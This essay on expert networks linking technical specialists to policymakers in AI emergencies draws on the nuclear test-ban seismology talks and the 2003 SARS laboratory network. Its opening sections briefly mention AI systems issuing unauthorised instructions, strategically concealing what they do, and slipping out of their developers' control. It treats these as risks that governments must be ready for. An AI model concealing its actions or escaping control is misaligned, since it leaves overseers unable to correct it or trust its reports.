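# Technical expert networks as channels to policymakers in an AI emergency

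## What a technical exchange network is and what it does in an emergency

A technical exchange network is a standing set of contacts among technical experts in several organisations or countries, through which they share findings and can reach policymakers. Governments need such contacts most when they must act on a technical failure that their own staff cannot explain. For example, an official might learn one morning that an AI service on which hospitals and banks rely has begun to send unauthorised instructions, and have until evening to decide whether to order it shut down. A shutdown would stop the harm if the fault lies in the model, but would cut off the hospitals needlessly if an intruder has only taken over a few customer accounts. The engineers who could tell which has happened work for the company that runs the service. Researchers at a university laboratory described a similar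 failure months ago, and a government institute in another country tested the model before its release, but the official may not know any of these people.

Her situation is an AI emergency, a fast-moving event in which an AI system's failure, misuse or unauthorised action causes or threatens serious harm, and governments must decide before anyone has settled the facts. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) sort possible AI crises by origin, using categories from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Malicious use would include engineering a pathogen with a model's help. A malfunction might cause cascading failures in an AI-controlled power grid. A systemic crisis could follow if the few large AI providers failed together and took down banks and food distributors. Wilkinson and colleagues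 expect one kind of crisis to set off another. On the first day, however, the official often does not know the origin, since an attack and a malfunction can produce the same symptoms.

The people who could resolve that doubt are spread across different organisations. Many work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Others work for AI security institutes (called AI safety institutes in some countries), which are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. The rest work in universities, security firms and independent testing organisations.

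### Three kinds of link

An expert-to-expert channel connects technical people in different organisations or states without passing through political leaders. An engineer sends a counterpart a log file or a test result and asks whether they have seen the same thing. Because no minister has to approve the exchange, it can go ahead even when two governments are barely speaking. Wilkinson and colleagues credit such channels with a large part in the response to the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. However, both experts may lack the authority to order any action.

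A second link therefore has to connect experts to someone with authority. *Scientific Advice During Crises* (2018), a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, says that crisis managers need advice that is relevant, timely, trusted and actionable. A correct finding may not be actionable. An official deciding whether to sign a shutdown order can do little with "the model shows anomalous tool use", but she can act on "closing these two functions would probably contain it, and we will know by four o'clock". The study notes that good researchers do not necessarily make good advisers in a crisis, and it recommends "brokers" who can work across ministries and disciplines.

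Decision-makers can also talk to each other through a back channel, a private line for use when official diplomacy is too slow or too public. The best-known example is the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A leader can use a back channel to assure another that an incident was an accident, but the leader who receives the assurance can't check it that way. She needs her own technical staff to check it, preferably people who already know their counterparts on the other side.

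Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from different countries who do not speak for their governments. They are suited mainly to periods between emergencies, because long, open discussions are too slow during one. Chatham House makes the same point about multilateral diplomacy. The dialogues are useful because they give participants a common language that remains after the talks end.

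### Before a crisis and during one

A network does much of its work between emergencies. It first has to agree on vocabulary, because people who use the same word for different things lose hours discovering the mismatch. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites nuclear safety, where the International Atomic Energy Agency supplies a standard classification of incidents so that operators and governments need not renegotiate meanings during one. For AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a graded scale for signs that people are losing control of a system. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed products. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, evidence that a system is strategically concealing what it does, or measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work.

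A scale is only useful if the people sending and receiving an alert have both adopted it, and that has not yet happened in AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) observes that developers publish substantially different danger thresholds and that no one can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the American research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response. There is therefore no settled trigger, meaning a condition agreed in advance that obliges someone to raise an alert or start a response. Without one, each engineer who sees something odd has to decide alone whether to alert an official.

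Experts also need to agree on tests. Tropical storm forecasting offers a good example. According to the OECD study, agencies in different countries run different models on the same data and compare the results before they advise the authorities, so forecasters learn of any disagreement before ministers do. To do the same for AI, laboratories would have to agree beforehand on how to reproduce a failure and what result would count as a reproduction.

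Names and telephone numbers matter too. Countries in the OECD's survey reported real difficulty in finding out who was responsible for scientific advice elsewhere, which slowed responses and led several people to ask for the same information. People inside a single company can also lack the right contacts. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a developer's new model accelerates AI research until control over it is lost. Some employees see the danger and could warn the government, but they do not know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously.

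Exercises test whether these arrangements work. Many crisis managers have taken part in role-playing drills, but the OECD says the scientists who would advise them are less familiar with such drills. It recommends holding joint drills and funding the experts who attend.

During an emergency, the first task is to diagnose what failed, where else it is happening and whether it is spreading. The answer usually arrives in stages. The OECD gives the example of a severe solar storm, which can reach the Earth within 17 to 24 hours of an eruption. Space-weather agencies warn governments at once, then rerun their forecasts as data come in to predict more precisely where, when and how hard the storm will hit. Crisis managers start preparing before the final forecast, which would come too late to act on, and narrow their preparations as the forecasts improve.

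A network has to supply an agreed statement of uncertainty along with its diagnosis. Officials cope better with one message that sets out what the experts all accept, what they dispute and which test would settle it than with three experts contradicting one another on television. The OECD study recommends that scientists keep room for their disagreements while giving decision-makers clear and consistent advice, which is difficult in practice. Formal review is seldom fast enough to help. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, one American agency relied on a two-day meeting of a scientific panel, which was quick by academic standards but would still be too slow for an official who has to decide by evening.

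She also needs options, such as a partial restriction, a software fix or a temporary disconnection of the hospitals, with an estimate of what each would break. And someone has to correct false reports, because rumours about a failing AI service would travel fast on social media, and a doctored screenshot could push a government into the wrong decision. An engineer who can ring the developer and ask whether the screenshot is real may save a day. The OECD found that informal contacts do much of this early work, sometimes because formal procedures have not yet started and sometimes because nobody designed them for the event.

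### Why officials turn to experts

An influential account of why governments listen to such people comes from political science. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can also claim authority over the knowledge that policy in that domain requires. Its members share four things:

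- principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act at all;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and how policy could affect it;
- notions of validity, meaning their own criteria for what counts as knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at the problem in the conviction that people will be better off.

Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists. Economists of one school can form such a community, but economists as a whole cannot, because they share methods but not aims. Interest groups do not qualify either, because their members share only aims and not an understanding of causes. Haas proposed distinguishing the two by how they would respond if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on.

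Haas attributes their influence to uncertainty. In a familiar dispute, a politician knows roughly who gains, who loses and which allies to call. Haas studied situations in which leaders lack adequate information about what is happening, or lack the general knowledge to predict what each course of action would bring. They then need specialists to explain how one thing leads to another and what an intervention would change, because raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions are not enough. A shock makes this need more acute. It breaks habits, can make standard procedures unworkable, and leaves leaders unsure which choice serves even their own political interests. Experts can then explain causes, trace the effects on other sectors, help a government work out where its interests lie, and draft the policy.

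Haas acknowledged that officials may consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to share the blame. He also noted that when experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. His evidence came from the articles in the special issue, which dealt with the ozone layer, whaling, nuclear arms control, food aid and similar subjects, on which governments negotiated for years. His mechanism ought to operate in an emergency, perhaps more strongly, but those cases do not test it over a single day. Later scholarship widened the evidence less than one might expect. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time.

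A technical exchange network is looser than an epistemic community. Security engineers at rival companies can trade warnings for years while disagreeing about every proposed AI law. They do need the third item on Haas's list, shared notions of validity, because a warning is useless to a laboratory that does not accept the sender's tests. A common policy aim might even be a handicap in an emergency. An official who knows that all her advisers have long campaigned for tighter rules may wonder whether they are using the failure to push for them.

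### The argument for building channels first

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones. Governments under pressure use the legal powers, forums and emergency procedures they already have, so expert channels should be in place, and in use, before an emergency.

The paper derives from its case studies four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance. Framing determines whether people see an incident as one company's problem or as a shared threat that justifies unusual measures. Authority tends to concentrate in a few decision-makers during a crisis. Decisions come quickly if others regard them as legitimate, but otherwise the response fragments, and the paper lists politicised expertise among the reasons for failures in the COVID-19 response. Pathways are the existing mandates, forums and procedures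 that turn a decision into action. Incentives determine whether the main parties keep the reforms going after the fear has passed. Expert networks bear most directly on pathways, but they also affect authority, because an adviser whom officials have known for years already has credibility that a stranger would have to earn.

Chatham House's main example of success is the 2007–08 financial crisis, when more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared and credit markets froze. Central banks and finance ministries in the United States and Europe coordinated emergency lending, guarantees and bailouts through institutions they already ran. Officials understood how financial contagion spreads and had a common language for it. All the major economies were suffering at once, so each had a reason to cooperate. Chatham House concludes from this that governments should invest in AI security institutes,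 technical exchange networks and draft agreements they can activate quickly.

The lesson is plausible, but the example supports only part of it. Central banks have money and legal powers that a network of experts lacks. The 2008 response shows that existing institutions can move fast, but the paper does not establish whether contacts among their technical staff made the difference. Conditions in 2008 were also unusually favourable. An AI failure might hit one country and spare its rival, and researchers still struggle to explain why models behave as they do. The paper acknowledges that the success of the response remains disputed, and that poorer countries had little say in rules that later bound them. It measures success by durable governance after the crisis, not by the quality of decisions on the first evening. Crisis-management researchers disagree about how much of a network must exist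 beforehand.

Standing arrangements are also preferable if damaging AI incidents become persistent, which Jackson (2026) suggests in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* may happen as companies and governments build AI agents into more of their systems. In that case, a team disbanded after one emergency would soon have to be reassembled.

### What developers know and governments do not

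Scientists in many countries can measure the effects of an earthquake or an epidemic for themselves, but the clearest evidence of an AI failure may be on the developer's own servers, in logs, internal test results and records of how engineers trained and recently changed the model. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do, how they behave and how they fail. They add that governments mostly lack the computing power and technical staff to examine the leading models independently, and the legal authority to compel disclosure. Regulators rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

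Companies have reasons to withhold information. A developer may not want competitors to learn what its model can do. It may also have found a weakness that attackers could exploit if it became public. Keeping that weakness secret is prudent, but not telling the government may be dangerous. Companies and officials can agree before an emergency on who may see such information and how it will be protected. Otherwise, lawyers would have to settle those terms during the emergency while officials waited.

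Some of the gap is closing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* records that some governments now require companies to report serious incidents, and AI security institutes have agreements with developers that give them access other public bodies lack. But a reporting requirement does not ensure that the government has an expert who can interpret a report within hours. Anyone can study openly released models, but as RAND warns, people can also run and modify them without a developer monitoring them, so there may be no company to call and no complete logs.

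For the official with the shutdown order, the most important link in any network is probably the one to people inside the company that developed the model. An institute abroad can tell her how the model behaved before release, and a university can suggest what the problem resembles. But only the company can tell her what the system did this morning, though it has a stake in the answer.

### Four questions for every case

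Emergencies as different as an epidemic and a runaway software agent can be hard to compare, and accounts of them tend to praise "cooperation" without describing what it consisted of. Four questions help with both problems.

1. Who was connected to whom, and did the contact exist before the emergency?
2. What information passed between them: raw data, a diagnosis, a recommendation, or only an assurance?
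3. How long did it take to reach someone who could decide?
4. What decision did it change?

The third question concerns the time to decision, the interval between the first technical sign of a problem and the first decision by someone with authority to act on it. An engineer may notice an anomaly days before anyone recognises it as a problem, so measuring from the first official alert can make a slow network look quick.

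The fourth question is the hardest to answer. Experts may have been in touch within the hour and passed on excellent data, but a minister may have acted for other reasons or might have done the same without them. The best evidence of their influence is a decision that officials reversed, delayed or narrowed after hearing something specific from them. If the record shows no such change, the network may still have been useful, but we can only guess at its effect on the decision.

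## Seismologists and the nuclear test ban, 1958–1996

In 1958, American and Soviet scientists first met to discuss how to detect secret nuclear tests, and in 1996 governments adopted a treaty built on such work. For most of that period there was no emergency, and often there were no negotiations. The case is still a useful starting point because the two sides were adversaries, the technical question was narrow, and much of what the experts told each other survives in verbatim records.

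Fear of radioactive fallout had put a test ban on the agenda. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. By 1957 the American and Soviet governments were willing to discuss a ban, but Washington wanted a working control system before any political agreement and Moscow wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower insisted on technical talks. The historian of science Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that experts could not solve a political problem, then agreed to the talks a month later.

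Tests in the air or the ocean are fairly easy to detect, because they release debris, sound and radio waves. A test deep underground may give off nothing detectable except seismic waves, which earthquakes produce too. A comprehensive ban would cover underground tests, so it seemed to depend on whether seismologists could tell those tests from earthquakes.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

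Monitoring starts when a seismometer registers a signal above the constant background trembling of the ground. Analysts then work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, use the arrival times to calculate where it happened, and finally try to identify what caused it. In 1958 they had only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion to learn from, an American test in Nevada called Rainier, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT). About ten earthquakes a day produce waves of similar size, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

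The experts of 1958 relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, which travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so some stations should record a first movement downwards. But a P-wave often grows gradually out of the background noise, so nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

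A better method compares an event's P-waves with its surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth. Underground explosions produce weak surface waves. When seismologists compared earthquakes and explosions in Nevada with P-waves of the same size, the earthquakes' surface waves were more than six times as large on average. Analysts can also rule out an explosion if the event was too deep for anyone to have drilled there. With these methods, seismologists could identify events worldwide down to about magnitude 4.5, but the surface-wave method came too late for the first round of negotiations, which ended in 1963.

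The size of the smallest explosion that a network could identify mattered because a state could test below it with little risk of being caught, and small tests were still useful to weapon designers. Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones, so a lower threshold brings in many more natural events, some of which the network will fail to explain. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained events, and Soviet leaders expected the inspectors to spy. Changing the threshold by half a unit of magnitude would therefore affect how many foreigners travelled around the Soviet Union.

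### Agreement in 1958, deadlock in 1959

The Conference of Experts brought scientists from eight countries to Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They had to weigh the number of monitoring stations, called control posts, against the size of explosion that the network could identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650. Sir William Penney, head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he believed could identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the remaining events, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. Both sides agreed to recommend a system similar to the one Penney had suggested.

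The next day, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations starting on 31 October and offered to suspend American tests for a year once they began. The findings reached him quickly because he had asked for the experts' talks and was waiting for the result.

However, the two governments had never agreed on what the talks were for. The Soviet government regarded them as a formality before a treaty and included a senior diplomat in its delegation. The US government wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible, and sent scientists with three junior observers from the State Department.

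The agreement lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States held more underground tests, and in January its negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the new data made detection look much harder. The Americans now thought Penney's system would identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, testified to Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then argued that setting off a bomb inside a large enough cavern, a method called decoupling, might shrink the seismic signal by a factor of as much as 300. A panel of American scientists thought a factor of ten more likely.

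In April 1959 Eisenhower narrowed his proposed test ban in response to technical evidence, limiting it to tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, but Khrushchev rejected the offer.

The experts met again in November and December 1959, as Technical Working Group 2, and could not agree on anything important. Barth found that scientists divided strictly by nationality. No Soviet scientist defended the seismograph that the Americans had used, and no American criticised it. They also disagreed about how the magnitude *M* of an explosion depends on its yield *Y* in kilotons. The Americans used all the measurements and got

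*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*.

The Soviet scientists left out readings that they thought unreliable, recalculated others and got

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

At one kiloton, log *Y* is zero, so the first formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the second gives 4.2. The American scientists estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as large as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet estimate was 3,000.

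Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had instructions to stress disagreement. Hans Bethe helped to present the decoupling theory, although he was a prominent American supporter of a ban. Some of the Soviet objections had merit. Many of the readings the Soviet scientists wanted to exclude came from stations between about 1,000 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the mantle weakens P-waves and so lowers the average. The delegations lacked what Haas calls shared notions of validity. They had no common instrument, magnitude scale or rule for discarding data. *Seismograph diplomacy*, a later history of the talks, also finds that the lack of standardised seismographs hampered the negotiations.

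Richards and Zavales conclude that the estimates given to American officials and legislators were much too pessimistic. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that analysts could mistake for a five-kiloton explosion was close to zero, not 100 to 500. Romney had very little data, so the error is understandable. But Richards and Zavales also point out that governments were asking scientists whether a given level of uncertainty was acceptable, which is a political judgement that better data would not have settled.

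### The partial ban of 1963

After 1959 the US Defense Department put large sums into seismology and paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, so the United States soon lowered its demand for inspections on Soviet territory from 12–20 a year to 8–10, while Khrushchev offered two or three.

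The Pugwash conferences were private meetings at which scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons. At the tenth, in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested monitoring a country from inside with sealed automatic recording stations, nicknamed "black boxes". The Soviet government took up the idea in the talks that autumn and offered three sites. American officials thought they might manage with seven, and the talks about sites ended in January 1963 without agreement. It is documented that a suggestion by six scientists became part of a government's negotiating position within months. Pugwash participants have credited the meetings with a larger role in the treaty of 1963, but changes of mind in private conversation are hard to verify, and the treaty did not provide for black boxes or any other system of verification.

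When negotiators met in Moscow that July, the American delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press. He tried to meet his Soviet counterparts but was told they were all away or unavailable. Within days the negotiators gave up on a comprehensive ban and agreed to prohibit tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

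### The Group of Scientific Experts

On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva (now the Conference on Disarmament) adopted a Swedish proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts, which would study how countries could cooperate in detecting seismic events. Governments nominated the members, so this was not a Track II dialogue, but the group could work on technical questions without waiting for treaty negotiations to begin, and it reported directly to the body that would negotiate any treaty. The fullest account of its work is Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna's *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismological institute. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout its twenty years, and he and his co-authors present the book as their own version of events.

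Experts wrote papers alone or together, and the secretary compiled them into common reports. Their first report, in 1978, proposed two levels of data. Every station would routinely send basic measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. A country could request the full recording, or waveform, of any event that looked suspicious. International data centres would combine the results.

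The group then tested its design three times. Ringdal and colleagues give these details:

| Test | Dates | Participants | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Short descriptions only, sent over the world's weather telecommunications system | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Short descriptions and waveforms | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra |
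| Third | January 1995 to March 2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations by the end | Continuous data from primary stations, and data on request from auxiliary ones | Arlington |

The first test exposed weaknesses in equipment and standardisation. In the second, four centres analysed the same events and took turns to merge their lists, and the group concluded that a real system should have only one centre. The software, which started from a guess at an event's location and then searched for signals that fitted, also proved inadequate. For the third test, American contractors adapted a Norwegian method that lays a grid over the Earth. For each grid point, the computer checks whether stations have recorded signals at the times expected for an event there, and it reports an event if enough of them match.

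Countries joined the third test more slowly than the group had hoped. The Norwegian institute NORSAR (1996) reported that new countries often needed money, equipment and training from others before they could join. The United States paid for the Arlington centre, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. Few other governments could have afforded to keep such an exchange going.

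Politics also limited what the experts could share. Until the mid-1980s the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to proceed gradually, and Soviet experts had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva for many years. That changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador endorsed the exchange of full waveforms. The following May a Soviet delegation visited the Norwegian stations. One of its members, Viktor Mikhailov, later became Russia's minister of atomic energy.

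### Instruments beside the test sites, 1986

A private group had meanwhile gone further than the governments. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. University scientists from California, Nevada and Colorado set up the first in Kazakhstan on 9 July, as they reported in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

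The project had an openly political aim, which NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes as showing that verification was no obstacle to a ban. One of the seismologists was more careful, telling the Los Angeles Times for its article *Seismology Experts* that "whether such questions are an impediment to a treaty is political." He added that he suspected the Soviets of having more than scientific motives. The Soviet leadership did see the publicity value, and its plans for the project included an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations.

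The agreement weakened a familiar argument against a ban, that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near its test site. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, by the Russian-born researchers Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), describes doubts about verification as a long-standing pretext for delay. Both governments still set limits on the project. In July the Soviet Union, then observing a moratorium on testing, had not decided whether the Americans could keep recording if tests resumed. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that US officials would not let the Soviet scientists visit the sites of the American equipment because the scientists did not represent their government.

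The expedition's effect on official policy is uncertain. The newspaper's editorial *It's Encouraging* noted that Moscow approved it shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. The timing suggests a connection, but Gorbachev's change of policy could explain both decisions.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions directly. They had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and many Americans suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding that limit. Part of the problem was that the young, active rock under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the old, stable rock of Kazakhstan transmits it well. The two 1988 explosions had similar yields, but a Norwegian station recorded magnitude 5.1 for the American one and 6.9 for the Soviet one. An analyst who ignored the difference in rock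 would have reported a huge Soviet violation. Ringdal and colleagues say that the controversy over yields ended there, and give their institute's methods part of the credit.

### From design to treaty

With the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing, and in January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament opened negotiations on a comprehensive ban. It directed the negotiators to take the Group of Scientific Experts' work into account. That mandate, published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, is evidence of the group's influence beyond its members' recollections.

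In March 1994 the group presented its plan for the third test, and the negotiators saw that they could transfer its data centre design directly to the treaty organisation. They took most of the 50 primary seismic stations from the test and adopted, with small changes, the group's proposal for what became 120 auxiliary stations. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

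The negotiation had taken just over two and a half years, compared with twelve for the Chemical Weapons Convention at the same conference. Preparation probably accounts for some of the difference, but the political climate was also unusually good. Besides seismic stations, the treaty's monitoring system has networks that detect sound waves in the air and the oceans and collect radioactive particles and gases. Countries had shared little knowledge of those techniques, so specialists had to establish during the talks what each could achieve. They still finished in time, so a treaty might have been possible without the two decades of exchange on seismic monitoring, though that work gave negotiators a tested seismic system and saved money.

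### Political will and entry into force

By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had demanded in 1963. Yet serious negotiation on a comprehensive ban did not resume until 1994, apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s. This delay suggests that detection was not the main obstacle. Many American officials and weapons scientists wanted to continue testing, however well seismologists could detect the tests. Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the partial ban by promising them an extensive programme of underground tests.

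Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives experts a larger role, though he writes about the idea of nuclear arms control as a whole, not seismology in particular. He argues that an American epistemic community developed the idea, which spread to other countries and became a shared international practice. Leaders had no experience of nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations depended on the experts' theories and models. He also found that the community was a collection of factions united mainly against common rivals, and that politicians selected which of its ideas survived. The test ban fits that last point, since governments left the seismologists' design unused for years and adopted it when they wanted a treaty.

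The experts could not resolve the dispute over when the treaty should take effect. The negotiators required ratification by 44 named states, all with nuclear reactors, which gave each state a veto. India objected to that formula and to the lack of a timetable for nuclear disarmament. The US Senate rejected ratification in 1999. Eight of the 44 ratifications were still missing in late 2021, and Russia withdrew its own in 2023. The treaty has never entered into force, so no state can yet request an on-site inspection under it.

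The monitoring network operates anyway, and it detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Its staff reported them to the signatory states in special sessions. Under the treaty, the data centre in Vienna supplies data and lists of events, but each government must judge for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. Norway keeps seismologists on duty around the clock to advise its foreign ministry. Many poorer countries receive the same data but may have nobody who can interpret it.

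## The laboratories that identified SARS in 2003

Over a weekend in March 2003, the World Health Organization (WHO) telephoned eleven laboratories and asked them to find the cause of a new pneumonia. A month later the laboratories announced that it was a previously unknown coronavirus. The disease, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), killed 774 of the 8,098 people known to have caught it before transmission stopped that July (Drosten, Doerr and colleagues, *SARS Molecular Detection External Quality Assurance*, 2004). Unlike the seismologists, who had twenty years to test their system before governments wrote it into a treaty, the virologists worked while hospital wards were filling up, and officials had to make their first decisions without their help.

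### The contacts WHO already had

WHO formally launched the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) in April 2000, linking 112 existing networks to detect outbreaks, check reports and send help. According to WHO's May 2003 status report, *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)*, WHO and its partners investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries between January 1998 and March 2002. One of their tools was a Canadian program that searched more than 950 news feeds and discussion groups for key words. It collected over 18,000 items a day, of which about 200 were worth a closer look, and gave the first hint of about 40 per cent of the outbreaks WHO later verified.

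GOARN also included WHO's influenza network, founded in 1947 to guide the yearly choice of vaccine and to watch for strains that might start a pandemic. Its laboratories tested the first samples from Hanoi, Singapore and Hong Kong and found neither influenza nor any other known cause of pneumonia. WHO then modelled the SARS network on the influenza network and drew some of the members from it, including the Rotterdam and Paris laboratories, both national influenza centres.

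According to *A multicentre collaboration to investigate the cause of severe acute respiratory syndrome* (Stöhr, 2003), WHO looked for laboratories with experience of many kinds of virus, access to patient samples, and a history of working with WHO on international investigations. This meant that WHO mostly contacted people it already knew.

### From a ward in Hanoi to a global alert

On 28 February Carlo Urbani, a WHO epidemiologist in Hanoi, examined a patient with severe pneumonia and could find no cause. He notified WHO's regional office, and headquarters went on heightened alert. The patient had caught the disease in Hong Kong, at a hotel where a sick doctor from Guangdong, a province in southern China, had infected at least twelve other guests and visitors. Some of them took it to Singapore and Toronto. By 10 March at least 22 staff at the Hanoi hospital were ill, and on 12 March WHO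 issued a global alert. Urbani had also caught the disease, and he died on 29 March.

A phone call between two doctors led to one of the quickest decisions of the outbreak. A Singaporean physician who had treated early patients was about to fly home from New York when he told a colleague that he had the same symptoms. The colleague told the health authorities, who notified WHO at 2 a.m. Geneva time on 15 March. WHO identified the flight, and the physician and two relatives were isolated in Frankfurt before the plane continued to Singapore. Germany had no further cases linked to them.

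Later that morning WHO issued a second, stronger alert. It still did not know the cause and had not fully ruled out a dangerous strain of influenza. But antibiotics and antiviral drugs were not working, 25 of 26 infected hospital staff in Hanoi had rapidly gone into respiratory failure, and the disease seemed to have reached North America and Europe.

### How rivals agreed to share

All eleven laboratories accepted WHO's invitation. Three were in Hong Kong and the others in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compared their first results on 17 March and then held a teleconference every day. Between calls they posted electron microscope pictures, test protocols, results and genetic sequences on a secure WHO website.

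The laboratories also posted primers, the short pieces of genetic material that direct a PCR test to a particular virus. A laboratory with another's primer sequences could run the same test on its own patients and report the results at the next call. The laboratories also sent each other samples, so several could test samples from the same patient at once by different methods. The American and Soviet seismologists of 1959 lacked this advantage because each side distrusted readings from the other's instruments.

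WHO's confidentiality rules allowed members to use shared data only to advance the joint project, and to pass a result outside the network only if the laboratory that produced it agreed. The network also kept laboratory data separate from national case counts, which made it less likely that a scientist's results would publicly contradict a health ministry's figures.

Scientists in the network gave up secrecy for a few weeks but could still claim their discoveries. WHO (2003) stated that the members should get "full credit" for the network's achievement. They could also publish their work under their own names. *Coronavirus as a possible cause of severe acute respiratory syndrome* (Peiris, Lai and colleagues, 2003) described the Hong Kong findings. The American laboratory's paper, *A novel coronavirus associated with severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), went online six days before the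 joint announcement.

David Heymann, who ran WHO's work on communicable diseases, told the US Senate that laboratories had openly shared the "well-guarded secret techniques" behind their competitive edge (U.S. Embassy in Tokyo, *U.N. Health Official Praises World Effort on SARS*, 2003). It is hard to tell how much the rules contributed to this openness, because the members were also alarmed by the disease and many had worked together before.

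### Thirty days to a cause

The table sets the laboratories' progress beside WHO's decisions, using the chronologies of Stöhr, Heymann and WHO.

| Date in 2003 | Laboratory work | WHO alerts and travel advice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Influenza laboratories are testing samples | First global alert |
| 15 March | WHO begins telephoning laboratories | Second alert, with a case definition |
| 17 March | The eleven laboratories compare first results | |
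| 18–20 March | Several report signs of a paramyxovirus | |
| 21 March | Hong Kong University reports growing an unknown virus from two patients | |
| 22–23 March | The US laboratory sees coronavirus-like particles, then confirms the family from a genetic sequence | |
| 27 March | WHO reports that several studies point to a new coronavirus | Affected areas should screen departing air passengers |
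| 2 April | Experiments on monkeys are under way | Travellers should postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong |
| 16 April | The network announces that the coronavirus causes SARS | |

The first lead, a paramyxovirus, was wrong. On 18 March German scientists reported seeing a virus of this family, which includes measles, in samples from a patient in Frankfurt. The same day a Hong Kong laboratory reported signs of human metapneumovirus, which is also a paramyxovirus. The Rotterdam laboratory had discovered that virus, so it sent a car to Frankfurt overnight to fetch samples. By 21 March it had established that the Frankfurt samples did not contain metapneumovirus and had sent test kits to Singapore and Hong Kong so that others could check their patients.

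That same day Hong Kong University e-mailed the network about an unknown virus it had found. Its scientists had tested blood samples without knowing whose they were, and found rising levels of antibodies to the virus in patients but none in people who had given blood long before the outbreak. Within five days laboratories in several countries had detected a coronavirus in their own samples.

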